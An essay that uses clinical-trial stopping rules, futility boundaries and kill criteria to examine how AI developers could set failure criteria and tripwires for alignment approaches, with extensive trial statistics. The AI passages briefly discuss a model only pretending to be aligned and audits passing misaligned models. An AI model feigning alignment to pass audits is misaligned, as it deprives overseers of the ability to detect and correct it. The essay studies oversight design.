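# Clinical-trial stopping rules and program kill criteria as models for AI safety tripwires

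## What stopping rules, kill criteria and tripwires decide

A stopping rule is the part of a clinical trial's written plan, or protocol, that specifies which interim results should end the trial early. Companies and governments use similar rules for projects, called kill criteria, which state in advance the conditions under which they will end a project. The usual term in AI safety is tripwire, a condition stated in advance that should trigger a stated response, such as a pause in training. People set all three in advance for much the same reason. Those who have put years of work and a lot of money into a treatment, an aircraft or a research programme tend to interpret doubtful results favourably, so they commit to what they will do before the results come in.

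AI developers have adopted tripwires mainly for dangerous abilities in their models. It is harder to decide whether an alignment approach (a method or family of methods for making AI systems reliably act as their developers intend) has failed. At least one large developer has said publicly that it might have to make that decision one day.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), describes three kinds of scenario for how hard it could be to make AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, the techniques of 2023 are largely sufficient. The statement cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, and Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating using a written list of principles. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering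 effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic promised that in that last case it would gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act against the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" world, it allowed for a milder response: halting AI progress while safety research caught up.

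Anthropic described two lines of work, one on making AI systems safer and one on measuring how safe they are. In the pessimistic case, where the safety problem is insoluble, the safety techniques will fail, and Anthropic called that failure "a key indicator" that the problem is insoluble. The measurements would then serve as evidence to convince everyone else.

This is the outline of a failure criterion, a condition under which people would declare that an alignment approach has failed. It lacks nearly everything someone would need to apply it. Anthropic did not specify which techniques have to fail, on which models, by what measure or by what date, and it named no one to decide whether they had failed. Without a date, a researcher can always report that a technique has not worked yet. In the same text, the company promised public commitments to develop systems beyond a certain level of capability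 only if they met safety standards, and an independent outside organisation to evaluate both capabilities and safety. Yet it promised no outside evaluator for the research programme.

Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, a problem that more precise drafting would not solve. If its oversight research went well, it expected to have models that appeared aligned even under very hard tests. That result would fit both the best case and one of the worst, in which the model is only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart was close to impossible by most methods and "merely very difficult" with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's internal workings. A criterion that counts visible failures would therefore never be met in the scenario where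 it matters most. Anthropic proposed assuming that the pessimistic scenario may be the real one until there is sufficient evidence against it. This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but Anthropic defined "sufficient" no more precisely than "failure".

This was a statement of outlook. Anthropic wrote that it held its research plans loosely and would change direction on evidence, and any number it had chosen in 2023 would probably have been arbitrary. But the more concrete procedure it described later has the same gap. *Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay on aligning AI systems of roughly human-expert ability, proposes that developers train a model, audit it by many methods, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned or they find themselves "repeatedly failing in consistent ways", in which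 case they should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment does not seem tractable. This is perhaps the closest Anthropic has come to a stopping rule in its writing on the subject, though it doesn't specify how many failed rounds count as repeated or how alike the failures have to be.

One result is that informed people disagree about where things stand even when they look at the same record. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of five difficulty levels for alignment, running from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to impossible. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* treats uncertainty about where alignment falls on that scale as a major reason experts differ so widely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models to be pretty well aligned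 but found little evidence to rule out the Apollo level. Over two years, he lowered his estimate of the chance that a model's initial training on text alone would produce catastrophic misalignment from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. That is an honest way to update on evidence, but he attached no decision to any particular value.

By September 2026 the tone had changed. Hubinger wrote, in a post reproduced in Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. Joe Benton, a researcher who had just left the company, said in an interview carried in NDTV's *Resignations, Slowdown Calls* that nobody can oversee the models at the scale on which developers now train them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that Anthropic researchers were "sounding the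 alarm". This was probably not the alarm of 2023, since these were individuals, and saying that there is no plan yet is a weaker claim than having shown that no plan can work. But Anthropic never specified what would count, so the point is open to argument. A critical post, *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent*, treats the matter as settled. It says the company originally planned to start a race to the top on safety that would either solve alignment or produce evidence that nobody can verify it, and that this plan failed. Another critic, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's conduct that it means to race to the most capable AI "it thinks it can control" and pause there, which would leave the company itself to judge when to stop.

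### Three things called tripwires

Much of the writing on AI tripwires concerns something other than the failure of an approach, and the shared word hides this.

In AI policy, "tripwire" usually means a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards or a halt. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes that if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. One of his six candidates is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage to society, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion. He also wanted each tripwire to have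 a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could in principle run and use for key decisions. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Because a limit eval would be difficult and expensive to run, he also meant it as a guide for designing cheaper, more practical tests, which a model would be likely to fail only if it would fail the limit eval too. Neither of Anthropic's two texts describes a comparable test for the failure of an approach.

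In an older usage, a tripwire is an alarm on a running system. LessWrong's *Tripwire* defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts the system down automatically. An EA Forum entry traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists tripwires, confinement and deliberate limits on an AI's abilities among the methods for restricting what it can do. Bostrom distinguished these from methods that shape the AI's goals.

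A failure criterion sets in advance the point at which a developer should give up on a method, such as a way of overseeing models during training. This differs from a capability threshold or an alarm. If a model trained with the method turns out to be able to help with weapons, it has crossed a capability threshold, but that is no evidence against the method. If a monitor catches the model deceiving its users and cuts it off, the alarm has worked, and the cause may be a batch of badly labelled training data that engineers can fix in a week. But if the same deception returns after every fix, in each new generation of models, for three years, a reasonable person would at some point give up on the method. An approach may also be hopeless for future systems even though every model now in use is harmless and no alarm has gone off.

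### The parts of a clinical trial

Medicine has the most practice in setting such points. A new drug normally passes through three phases of testing in people before a regulator decides whether to allow its sale. Phase 1 tests it in a few dozen people, mainly to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in a larger group, often a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials are larger still and compare the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment. The company or agency that pays for a trial, called the sponsor, is responsible for it.

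In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to groups, or arms, so that the arms differ systematically only in the treatment. The trial's endpoint is the outcome used to judge whether the drug works, such as death within a year. Deaths can take a long time to accumulate, so researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one that matters. For example, they may measure tumour shrinkage instead of survival. A surrogate is only as reliable as its link to the real outcome, and some drugs shrink tumours without helping patients live longer.

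Two error rates govern the size of a trial. The false-positive rate is the chance of reporting an effect when there is none, and researchers usually hold it at 5 per cent. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists, and 80 or 90 per cent is customary. Say that 30 per cent of patients die within a year on the existing treatment and the sponsor hopes to bring that down to 20 per cent. A standard approximation for the number of patients in each arm is

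n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.3 − 0.2)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent false-positive rate and 1.28 to 90 per cent power. The answer is about 390 patients per arm. If the drug only brings deaths down to 25 per cent, the same power takes about 1,670 per arm, more than four times as many.

Power also determines how informative a negative result is. With 50 patients per arm, the trial would detect the hoped-for fall from 30 to 20 per cent only about one time in five, so failing to find it would be very weak evidence that the drug doesn't work. The test's power matters in the same way when someone judges that an alignment approach has failed because a test came out badly, or that it is still viable because a test found nothing wrong.

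Stopping rules apply at interim analyses, which are planned looks at the results before a trial is complete. In *Decisions About Early Termination*, Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues give three general grounds for ending a trial early: futility, when it is unlikely to reach its scientific objective; safety, when the harms clearly outweigh the possible benefits; and efficacy, when the treatment is already doing better than its comparator. They advise the sponsor and the data monitoring committee, an independent group that sees the results while the trial runs, to set the thresholds together before the study begins. A well-run trial therefore has a measurement, a timetable and a designated group to review the results before the first patient enrols, all of which Anthropic left out.

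Such a rule decides a fairly narrow question, though. A finding of futility ends a trial, but the drug may still work at another dose or in other patients, and the sponsor has to decide separately whether to test that. Similarly, Morain and colleagues note that when a trial is run in ordinary medical practice, stopping it as soon as a benefit crosses a statistical boundary does not guarantee that health systems will adopt the treatment.

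### Gates and kill criteria

The sponsor's managers decide whether to abandon the drug itself, and they have their own tools, such as gates and kill criteria. A gate is a scheduled decision point at which a project needs approval to enter its next stage, and it may include a kill criterion.

A woman who sells cakes from a market stall wants to open a café, and her brother has agreed to lend her half of the £60,000 it will cost. In January they agree to meet in the last week of March, before she signs the lease. He will release his money only if they both decide at that meeting to go ahead, which makes the meeting a gate. They also agree to drop the plan if the stall is not taking £800 a week by then, which is a kill criterion. Without the kill criterion, they would discuss only how things felt, and without the meeting, they might not add up the takings in March.

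March comes and the stall is taking £740. It has rained for most of the month, and she has already picked out the chairs.

### When a rule is binding

A rule is binding if people obey it when its condition is met and they would rather continue. Takings of £740 test whether the café rule is binding. Takings of £900 would not have tested this, and neither would takings of £150, since she would have given up without any rule. Evidence about whether a rule is binding is therefore scarce. Even if a company publishes impressive kill criteria and cancels a dozen projects under them, an outsider cannot tell whether the criteria changed any decision unless somebody powerful wanted at least one of those projects to continue.

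AI developers' pause commitments raise the same doubt. Karnofsky deliberately left enforcement aside and wrote only about where the tripwires should be. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects that a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find some other way around it. He would like developers to honour thresholds even then. This makes sense, because almost any crossing can look harmless to people who want to carry on. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the company's rewritten 2026 safety policy is a plan of action and contains no real commitments, because Anthropic could alter it at any time.

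Statisticians use the word "binding" in a different sense. A futility boundary is a limit on the interim results beyond which a trial looks unlikely to succeed. Stopping there also prevents a few false successes, because some trials of useless drugs would otherwise have recovered by luck. A statistician can include this reduction when calculating the false-positive rate, and can then set a slightly easier standard for success. The boundary is then called binding, because the calculation holds only if the trial stops whenever its results cross the line. If the sponsor continues anyway, the true false-positive rate may be higher than the stated one. With a non-binding boundary, the statistician leaves the reduction out of the calculation, so the sponsor can continue without making it invalid.

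This arithmetic doesn't force anyone to stop. A sponsor can override a binding futility boundary and publish a misleading error rate. A non-binding boundary can also be binding in the ordinary sense, if a sponsor that badly wants to continue stops there anyway, perhaps because its monitoring committee insisted.

If the woman with the cake stall gives up her café at £740, the most likely reason is that half the money was her brother's and he would not release it. The wording of their agreement had little to do with it. Trial boundaries, regulators' orders, company gates and cancellation laws all need a similar explanation of why the people in charge obeyed when they wanted to go on.

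## Repeated looks at the data and the boundaries that allow for them

The main statistical part of a stopping rule is its boundary, the strength of evidence that a trial must reach at each interim analysis before its monitoring committee considers stopping. Boundaries have to be calculated differently from the threshold for an ordinary test of a drug's effect, because that test has its stated error rate only if researchers run it once.

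### Why a 5 per cent test fails when researchers repeat it

At each look, a statistician calculates a z-value by dividing the difference between the two arms by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. If the drug does nothing, z still falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 per cent of the time, which is the false-positive rate of a single test with those limits. Testing again after more patients have joined raises the overall false-positive rate, because an ineffective drug has a second chance to cross a limit.

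Suppose the looks come after equal batches of patients, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the z-values of the separate batches. The z-value for everything collected up to look k is

Z_k = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k) / √k

and the trial reports a false effect if any one of these passes 1.96. If five looks were independent, the chance of that would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. But each look includes all the patients from the looks before it, and this overlap brings the figure down. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) worked out the true rates, which for normally distributed data are about 14 per cent after five looks and 19 per cent after ten. The rate keeps rising slowly towards 100 per cent. A researcher who tests for ever will eventually get a significant result for a drug that does nothing.

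Website designers who compare two versions of a page have the same problem. Miller's *How Not To Run an A/B Test* puts the false-positive rate at 26.1 per cent for an experimenter who tests after every observation.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial in which patients in both arms had the same 30 per cent chance of doing well. With 143 patients in each arm, 45 had done well in one and 29 in the other. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the treatments are equally good, was 0.042, so the result passed the 5 per cent test, though it had not with 142 patients in each arm. At the end of the trial, the numbers of patients who had done well still differed by 16, but this was a difference of only 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.212.

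Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a procedure in which developers retrain and audit a model until it appears well aligned. This procedure has a related weakness. If each audit had a 5 per cent chance of passing a misaligned model, and ten rounds produced misaligned models, the chance of at least one passing would be about 40 per cent (assuming the audits err independently, which they probably don't). Anthropic's developers would also look for the cause of each warning sign, which should help, but anyone judging the final clean audit would still need to know how many audits came before it.

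### Four ways to set the limits

The simplest remedy is to raise the limit by the same amount at every look. Pocock's method uses a single constant c for all K looks, and statisticians find it numerically by solving

Pr(|Z_k| ≥ c for at least one look k) = 0.05

for a drug that does nothing. With five equally spaced looks, c is about 2.41, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016 each time. For ten looks, McPherson calculated in 1974 that a limit of 1.07 per cent at each look keeps the overall rate at 5 per cent, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

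The drawback of Pocock's rule is that its higher limit also applies at the final analysis. A trial that runs its full course and finishes with a z-value of 2.2 fails under this rule, although the same result would have counted as a success if nobody had looked at the data earlier.

O'Brien and Fleming avoided most of this loss by holding a different quantity constant. They put a fixed limit on the running total x₁ + … + x_k, which equals √k × Z_k. In terms of z, the rule is to stop when

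|Z_k| ≥ C × √(K/k)

With five looks, C is about 2.04 and the limits are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. A useless drug would cross the first limit about once in 200,000 trials, and the last limit is barely above the ordinary 1.96. An O'Brien–Fleming-type design can need substantially fewer patients than a Pocock-type design. In a reanalysis of a multiple myeloma trial in *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, the O'Brien–Fleming-type design needed 702 patients and the Pocock-type design needed 838.

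The Haybittle–Peto rule needs hardly any calculation. Investigators stop early only if z reaches 3, and they use the ordinary 1.96 at the final analysis. A z-value beyond 3 has a probability of 0.0027, so four interim looks can add at most 4 × 0.0027 to the 5 per cent false-positive rate, for a total of 6.1 per cent. The real figure is lower because the looks share data. Some versions use a p-value of 0.001, or a z-value of about 3.3, which makes the excess negligible.

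Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's constants assume that someone has fixed the number and spacing of the looks, whereas committees meet when their members are free and patients enrol faster or slower than planned. Lan and DeMets therefore treated the false-positive rate as a budget. They defined a function α(t), where t is the fraction of the planned data already in hand. It starts at zero and reaches the full allowance when t = 1. At each look the statistician spends whatever has become available since the last one, by finding the limit c_k that solves

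Pr(no earlier crossing, and Z_k ≥ c_k) = α(t_k) − α(t_{k−1})

*An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* gives spending functions that imitate the two older methods. With an allowance of 2.5 per cent in the direction of benefit, half of the usual 5, the O'Brien–Fleming version is

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This function spends almost nothing by the first of five looks, 0.04 per cent by the second, 0.38 by the third, 1.2 by the fourth and the full 2.5 by the fifth. The Pocock version, 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t), spends the allowance much more evenly.

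If the third look comes when half the data are in, instead of the expected 60 per cent, the O'Brien–Fleming version gives a stricter limit, about 2.99 instead of 2.68. But the dates of the looks must not depend on the results. A committee that calls an extra meeting because the last z-value came close to the limit can push the error rate above 5 per cent.

The following table applies these limits to an invented trial whose z-values in favour of the drug are 2.05, 2.50, 2.70, 3.10 and 3.20.

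| | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 | Trial stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed z | 2.05 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.10 | 3.20 | |
| Unadjusted test | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | Look 1 |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | Look 2 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 | Look 3 |
| Lan–DeMets, O'Brien–Fleming type | 4.88 | 3.36 | 2.68 | 2.29 | 2.03 | Look 3 |
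| Haybittle–Peto | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.96 | Look 4 |

All the adjusted methods keep the false-positive rate at or close to 5 per cent, so the choice between them depends on how much evidence people want before they act early. According to the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline that the agency published for comment, rules for stopping early for efficacy typically require highly persuasive results. One reason is that a trial that ends early collects less information about safety.

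### Why limits for harm are often looser

A committee that wrongly stops a trial for benefit may put a useless drug into general use. Wrongly stopping for harm is also a serious mistake, because patients may lose a useful drug, but it at least avoids exposing more volunteers to something that looked dangerous. Doctors also need less proof to leave an experimental drug alone than to start prescribing it.

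*A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* is a protocol for testing chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir/ritonavir, with looks planned at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the data. For benefit, the investigators used O'Brien–Fleming-type limits of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. For serious adverse events, they chose Pocock-type limits of 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36 because the study did not aim to prove definitively that the drugs were harmful. A z-value of 2.5 at the first look would therefore have crossed the limit for harm but been well below the limit for benefit.

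### The Women's Health Initiative

The best-documented use of such limits is in the Women's Health Initiative, a programme of trials sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. In one trial, 16,608 women past menopause took either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators hoped that the hormones would prevent heart disease, as many observational studies had suggested. They mainly feared that the hormones would cause breast cancer.

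*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the monitoring plan was developed. Statisticians invented sets of interim results, some better than expected and some worse, and asked members of the monitoring committee whether they would stop the trial in each case. They then set limits to fit the answers. The plan had O'Brien–Fleming limits for 15 half-yearly looks, with an overall two-sided error rate of 5 per cent for benefit and 10 per cent for harm. The investigators allowed more false alarms about harm because the participants were ostensibly healthy women, whom the trial had a particular duty to protect. For harms other than breast cancer, they divided the allowed error rate by seven, the number of outcomes involved, because each extra outcome adds another chance of a false alarm.

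The hormones might also prevent one disease while causing another, so the planners added a global index. For each woman, it recorded the time to the first of eight events: coronary heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, hip fracture, or death from another cause. The committee would consider stopping for harm only if a particular disease crossed its own limit and the z-value for the index was also below −1.0. The planners first considered weighting the diseases by their burden but found the weights hard to determine, so a hip fracture counted as much as a stroke.

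At the tenth look, with data up to the end of February 2002, the breast cancer result crossed its limit. Negative values in this table mean harm.

| Outcome | Planned (weighted) z | Limit for harm | Unweighted z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | −3.19 | −2.32 | −2.05 |
| Stroke | −2.33 | −3.25 | −2.41 |
| Blood clot in the lung | −2.17 | −3.25 | −3.23 |
| Coronary heart disease | −1.23 | −3.25 | −2.09 |
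| Global index | −1.62 | −1.00 | −2.38 |

The statisticians ran an extra analysis with two more months of data. The breast cancer figure weakened to −2.92, still beyond the limit. On 31 May the committee recommended stopping the trial, about three years before its planned end. The institute's director, who attended the meeting, accepted the recommendation.

The two sets of z-values differ because the planners expected the hormones to act slowly and designed a test that gave little weight to events soon after a woman joined. The weight rose from zero to its full value over three years for heart disease and over ten years for cancer. But the harm to the heart and blood vessels began early, and the weighted test was insensitive to it. Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues recall in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* that the committee deliberated for several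 years over this unexpected harm. At its request, the trial's investigators wrote to participants about the risks in 2000 and 2001. On the unweighted figures, no disease would have crossed its limit even in 2002. The boundary worked, but which disease crossed it depended on a guess about timing that was wrong for heart disease and fairly good for breast cancer.

A hazard ratio compares the rate of an event in the two arms, with 1 meaning no difference. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported hazard ratios of 1.26 for breast cancer, 1.29 for coronary heart disease and 1.41 for stroke, against 0.66 for hip fracture and 0.63 for colorectal cancer. In a year, 10,000 women on the hormones would have had 8 more breast cancers, 7 more coronary events, 8 more strokes and 8 more clots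 in the lung, but 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. Deaths were about equal in the two arms.

Critics questioned the breast cancer result because its unadjusted 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 1.00 to 1.59, which just included 1.00, the value for no effect. Adjusting for repeated looks widened the interval to 0.83 to 1.92. Longer follow-up has since supported the committee. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports a long-term ratio of 1.28, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.48.

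The case is fairly good evidence that a stopping rule can be binding. The trial ended at the first crossing that met the plan's conditions, even though medical opinion favoured the hormones and it had been an enormous investment. It probably helped that the committee's members had said in advance what results would persuade them. But apparent harm to healthy volunteers is about the easiest reason to accept for stopping a trial.

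The written limits left much to judgement in the companion trial of oestrogen alone. In late 2003 the z-value for stroke was −2.54, short of the limit of −2.79, and no other outcome had crossed its boundary. The committee could not agree on what to do. The institute convened a separate group to review the results and stopped that trial too, in February 2004.

### The price of stopping early for benefit

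Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate a drug's effect, because a trial is more likely to cross an early limit when chance has made the drug look better than it is. In the invented trial above, the estimated effect at look k is proportional to Z_k/√k. With the unadjusted test, the researchers would have stopped at the first look and reported an effect 43 per cent larger than the full trial found. The excess would have been 24 per cent under Pocock's limit and 9 per cent under O'Brien and Fleming's.

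*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured this by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, and on average it was 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early as in the others. If the trials that did not stop early found a 20 per cent reduction in risk, those that did would typically report 43 per cent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

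The large differences occurred in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. Having a formal stopping rule made no detectable difference once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events. This makes sense because a boundary controls how often a useless drug appears to work but does not by itself correct the size of the reported effect.

Several statisticians objected in letters to *JAMA*, which had published the study. Scott Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) argued that the comparison was circular, because Bassler and colleagues had sorted the trials by their results. Trials stop early when they find large effects, so the stopped trials will show larger effects than the rest even if the whole set is unbiased. Goodman, Donald Berry and Wittes added that leaving stopped trials out of a pooled estimate would bias it. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that stopped trials tend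 to overestimate benefit, but pointed out that methods to correct this already existed, though researchers used them too seldom.

There was also an ethical objection to prolonging a trial. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney cited a trial of combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, which stopped randomising after only 90 evaluable patients. After five years, 26 per cent of those who had received both treatments were alive, and none of the others were. It would have been hard to justify assigning more patients to the other arm to get a more precise estimate.

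In their reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori cited a second comparison they had made, between the stopped trials and all trials of the same question, including the stopped ones. The ratio was 0.85. They suspected that this figure understated the problem, partly because an apparent early success can discourage later trials that might have contradicted it.

The critics were right about the 0.71, which compares lucky trials with a group that excludes the luckiest. But 0.85 still represents a large bias, which would turn a true reduction of 20 per cent into a reported 32 per cent. A stopping rule need not cause much bias when averaged over every trial that uses it, including those that run to the end, but this is little help to a doctor who has only the report of a trial that stopped early. In its draft guideline, the FDA takes much the same position as Ellenberg and colleagues, warning that early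 stopping can bias estimates and asking sponsors to plan methods that adjust for it.

### Whether the stopping rule should matter at all

Some statisticians think stopping boundaries are based on a mistake. Suppose doctors treat patients in pairs, one with a new drug and one with an old, and the new drug does better in 9 pairs out of 12. If the doctors had planned to treat 12 pairs, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new drug would be 7.3 per cent if the drugs were equally good. If they had planned to continue until the old drug had done better in three pairs, the chance would be 3.3 per cent. The result passes a 5 per cent test only under the second plan, even though the patients and outcomes are the same under both.

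Let θ be the chance that the new drug wins a pair. Under either plan, the probability of the data is a constant multiplied by θ⁹(1 − θ)³, and only the constant depends on the plan. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence about θ depends only on the ratios of this probability at different values of θ. The constant cancels out of these ratios, so the stopping rule doesn't affect the evidence. Bayesian statisticians, who use the same expression to update a prior opinion about θ, reach the same conclusion.

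Anscombe (1963), in *Sequential Medical Trials*, took this side against Peter Armitage, who had made control of false positives and false negatives a primary requirement for trials that analyse results as they arrive. Anscombe thought doctors should interpret the observations the same way whatever stopping rule the investigator followed, and should decide when to stop by weighing the interests of patients in the trial against those of future patients.

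The usual objection to a rule that ignores stopping is that it is easy to exploit. A researcher who intends to continue until z passes 1.96 is certain to get there eventually, and her readers would want to know that this was her plan. In *Statistical Significance Tests*, Cox (1982) favoured measuring and controlling the probability of wrong conclusions, partly to guard against overinterpretation. Regulators have good reason to accept this argument, since the people who supply the data often profit from a favourable reading. The FDA's 2025 draft allows Bayesian designs when the reasons for them are clear, but treats limiting false positives as essential whichever statistical approach the sponsor uses.

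Researchers can control error without a schedule of looks. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) uses a geometric series to extend error spending to tests with no planned end. For example, a researcher could spend half of a 5 per cent allowance at the first look, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third and so on, without ever exceeding the total. But the limits become severe, with less than a hundredth of 1 per cent left to spend at the tenth look.

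E-values offer a more flexible solution, and one that uses likelihoods. Before the trial, the researcher chooses a specific effect that the drug might have. At any moment, the e-value is the probability of the data so far if the drug has that effect, divided by their probability if it has none. It starts at 1. For a drug that does nothing, its expected value stays at 1, like the money of a gambler who begins with £1 and makes only fair bets. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. In general,

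Pr(the e-value ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops as soon as he has £1/α, and let p be his chance of getting there. His expected money is at least p × £1/α, and fair bets cannot raise it above £1, so p is at most α. The proof does not depend on the number or timing of the looks, so a researcher can check the e-value whenever she likes, extend the trial, or stop for any reason, and the limit on false positives still holds.

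For the invented trial, suppose the researcher designed it with 90 per cent power, so that the hoped-for effect would produce an average final z-value of 3.24. With a fraction t of the data in hand, the e-value is

exp(3.24 × Z√t − 3.24² × t/2)

This comes to 6.8, 21, 38 and 120 at the first four looks. It has to reach 1/0.025, or 40, to match the 2.5 per cent allowance for benefit, so the trial narrowly misses the threshold at the third look and stops at the fourth.

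This e-value is a likelihood ratio, so someone who follows Anscombe can use it as evidence regardless of the stopping rule, while a regulator gets a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee fails if the researcher chooses the effect after seeing the data. The ratio for the best-fitting effect is exp(z²/2), and she can make this ratio as large as she likes by waiting long enough.

The flexibility also reduces power. At the planned end of the invented trial, z would have to be at least 2.76 for the e-value to reach 40, whereas O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires only 2.04. Because the five looks are already scheduled, O'Brien and Fleming's limits are the better choice. E-values are worth the extra data when nobody can say in advance how often people will look or when data collection will end.

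## Stopping because success has become unlikely

Interim results often fall between the limits for benefit and harm. The drug may look slightly better than the placebo, but by much less than the sponsor hoped. If the trial continues, several hundred more people may go through two years of injections and scans with little chance of a useful answer. A futility rule sets the point at which that chance is too small to justify continuing.

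Stopping early leaves a weaker negative result. Morain and colleagues point out that doctors who already use a treatment may need particularly strong evidence to change their minds, so a trial of a common treatment can be worth finishing even when both arms look the same.

### Conditional power

The usual measure of futility is conditional power, the chance that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumed true effect. It depends on the z-value at the interim analysis (Z), the fraction of the planned data collected so far (t) and the assumed effect, expressed as a drift (d). The drift is the average z-value that the complete trial would produce if the assumed effect were real. For a trial with 90 per cent power, the effect it was designed to detect has a drift of 3.24.

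The final z-value combines the data in hand with the data still to come:

final z = √t × Z + √(1 − t) × (z-value of the remaining data)

The z-value of the remaining data has an average of d√(1 − t) and a standard deviation of 1. The final z-value therefore has a mean of Z√t + d(1 − t) and a standard deviation of √(1 − t). With a final limit of 1.96,

conditional power = 1 − Φ([1.96 − Z√t − d(1 − t)] / √(1 − t))

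Suppose a trial is halfway through and Z is 0.5. If the drug has the hoped-for effect, the final z-value will average 0.35 + 1.62 = 1.97, just above the limit, and conditional power is about 51 per cent. But if the remaining patients respond as the first half did, the drift is only Z/√t, or 0.71, and conditional power is about 4 per cent. A committee would probably continue under the first assumption and stop under the second, even though the data are the same.

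Neither assumption is very good. The first ignores the fact that the results so far have been disappointing, and the second treats a noisy estimate from half a trial as though it were exact. Predictive power is a Bayesian compromise. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* defines it as a weighted average of conditional power, in which each possible effect counts in proportion to its probability given the interim data:

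predictive power = ∫ (conditional power at d) × (probability density of d given the data) dd

In a simple example, a doctor thinks before the trial that the drug is equally likely to have the hoped-for effect or no effect. The interim result is only 0.23 times as probable under the hoped-for effect as under no effect, so she lowers her probability of the hoped-for effect from 50 to 19 per cent. Her predictive power is then about 10 per cent. A colleague who started out 90 per cent sure that the drug had the hoped-for effect would still be 67 per cent sure after the same result.

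| What people assume about the drug | Chance of a significant final result |
|---|---|
| It has no effect | 1% |
| The current trend will continue | 4% |
| Even odds, before the trial, of the hoped-for effect or none | 10% |
| Nine-to-one odds, before the trial, of the hoped-for effect | 35% |
| It has the hoped-for effect | 51% |

If the protocol requires stopping when the chance of success falls below 20 per cent, the decision depends on whose assumption about the treatment's effect goes into the calculation. Averaging over different assumptions doesn't remove this problem, because an enthusiast and a sceptic will start with different odds for each one, but it does require them to state those odds.

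### How readily to give up

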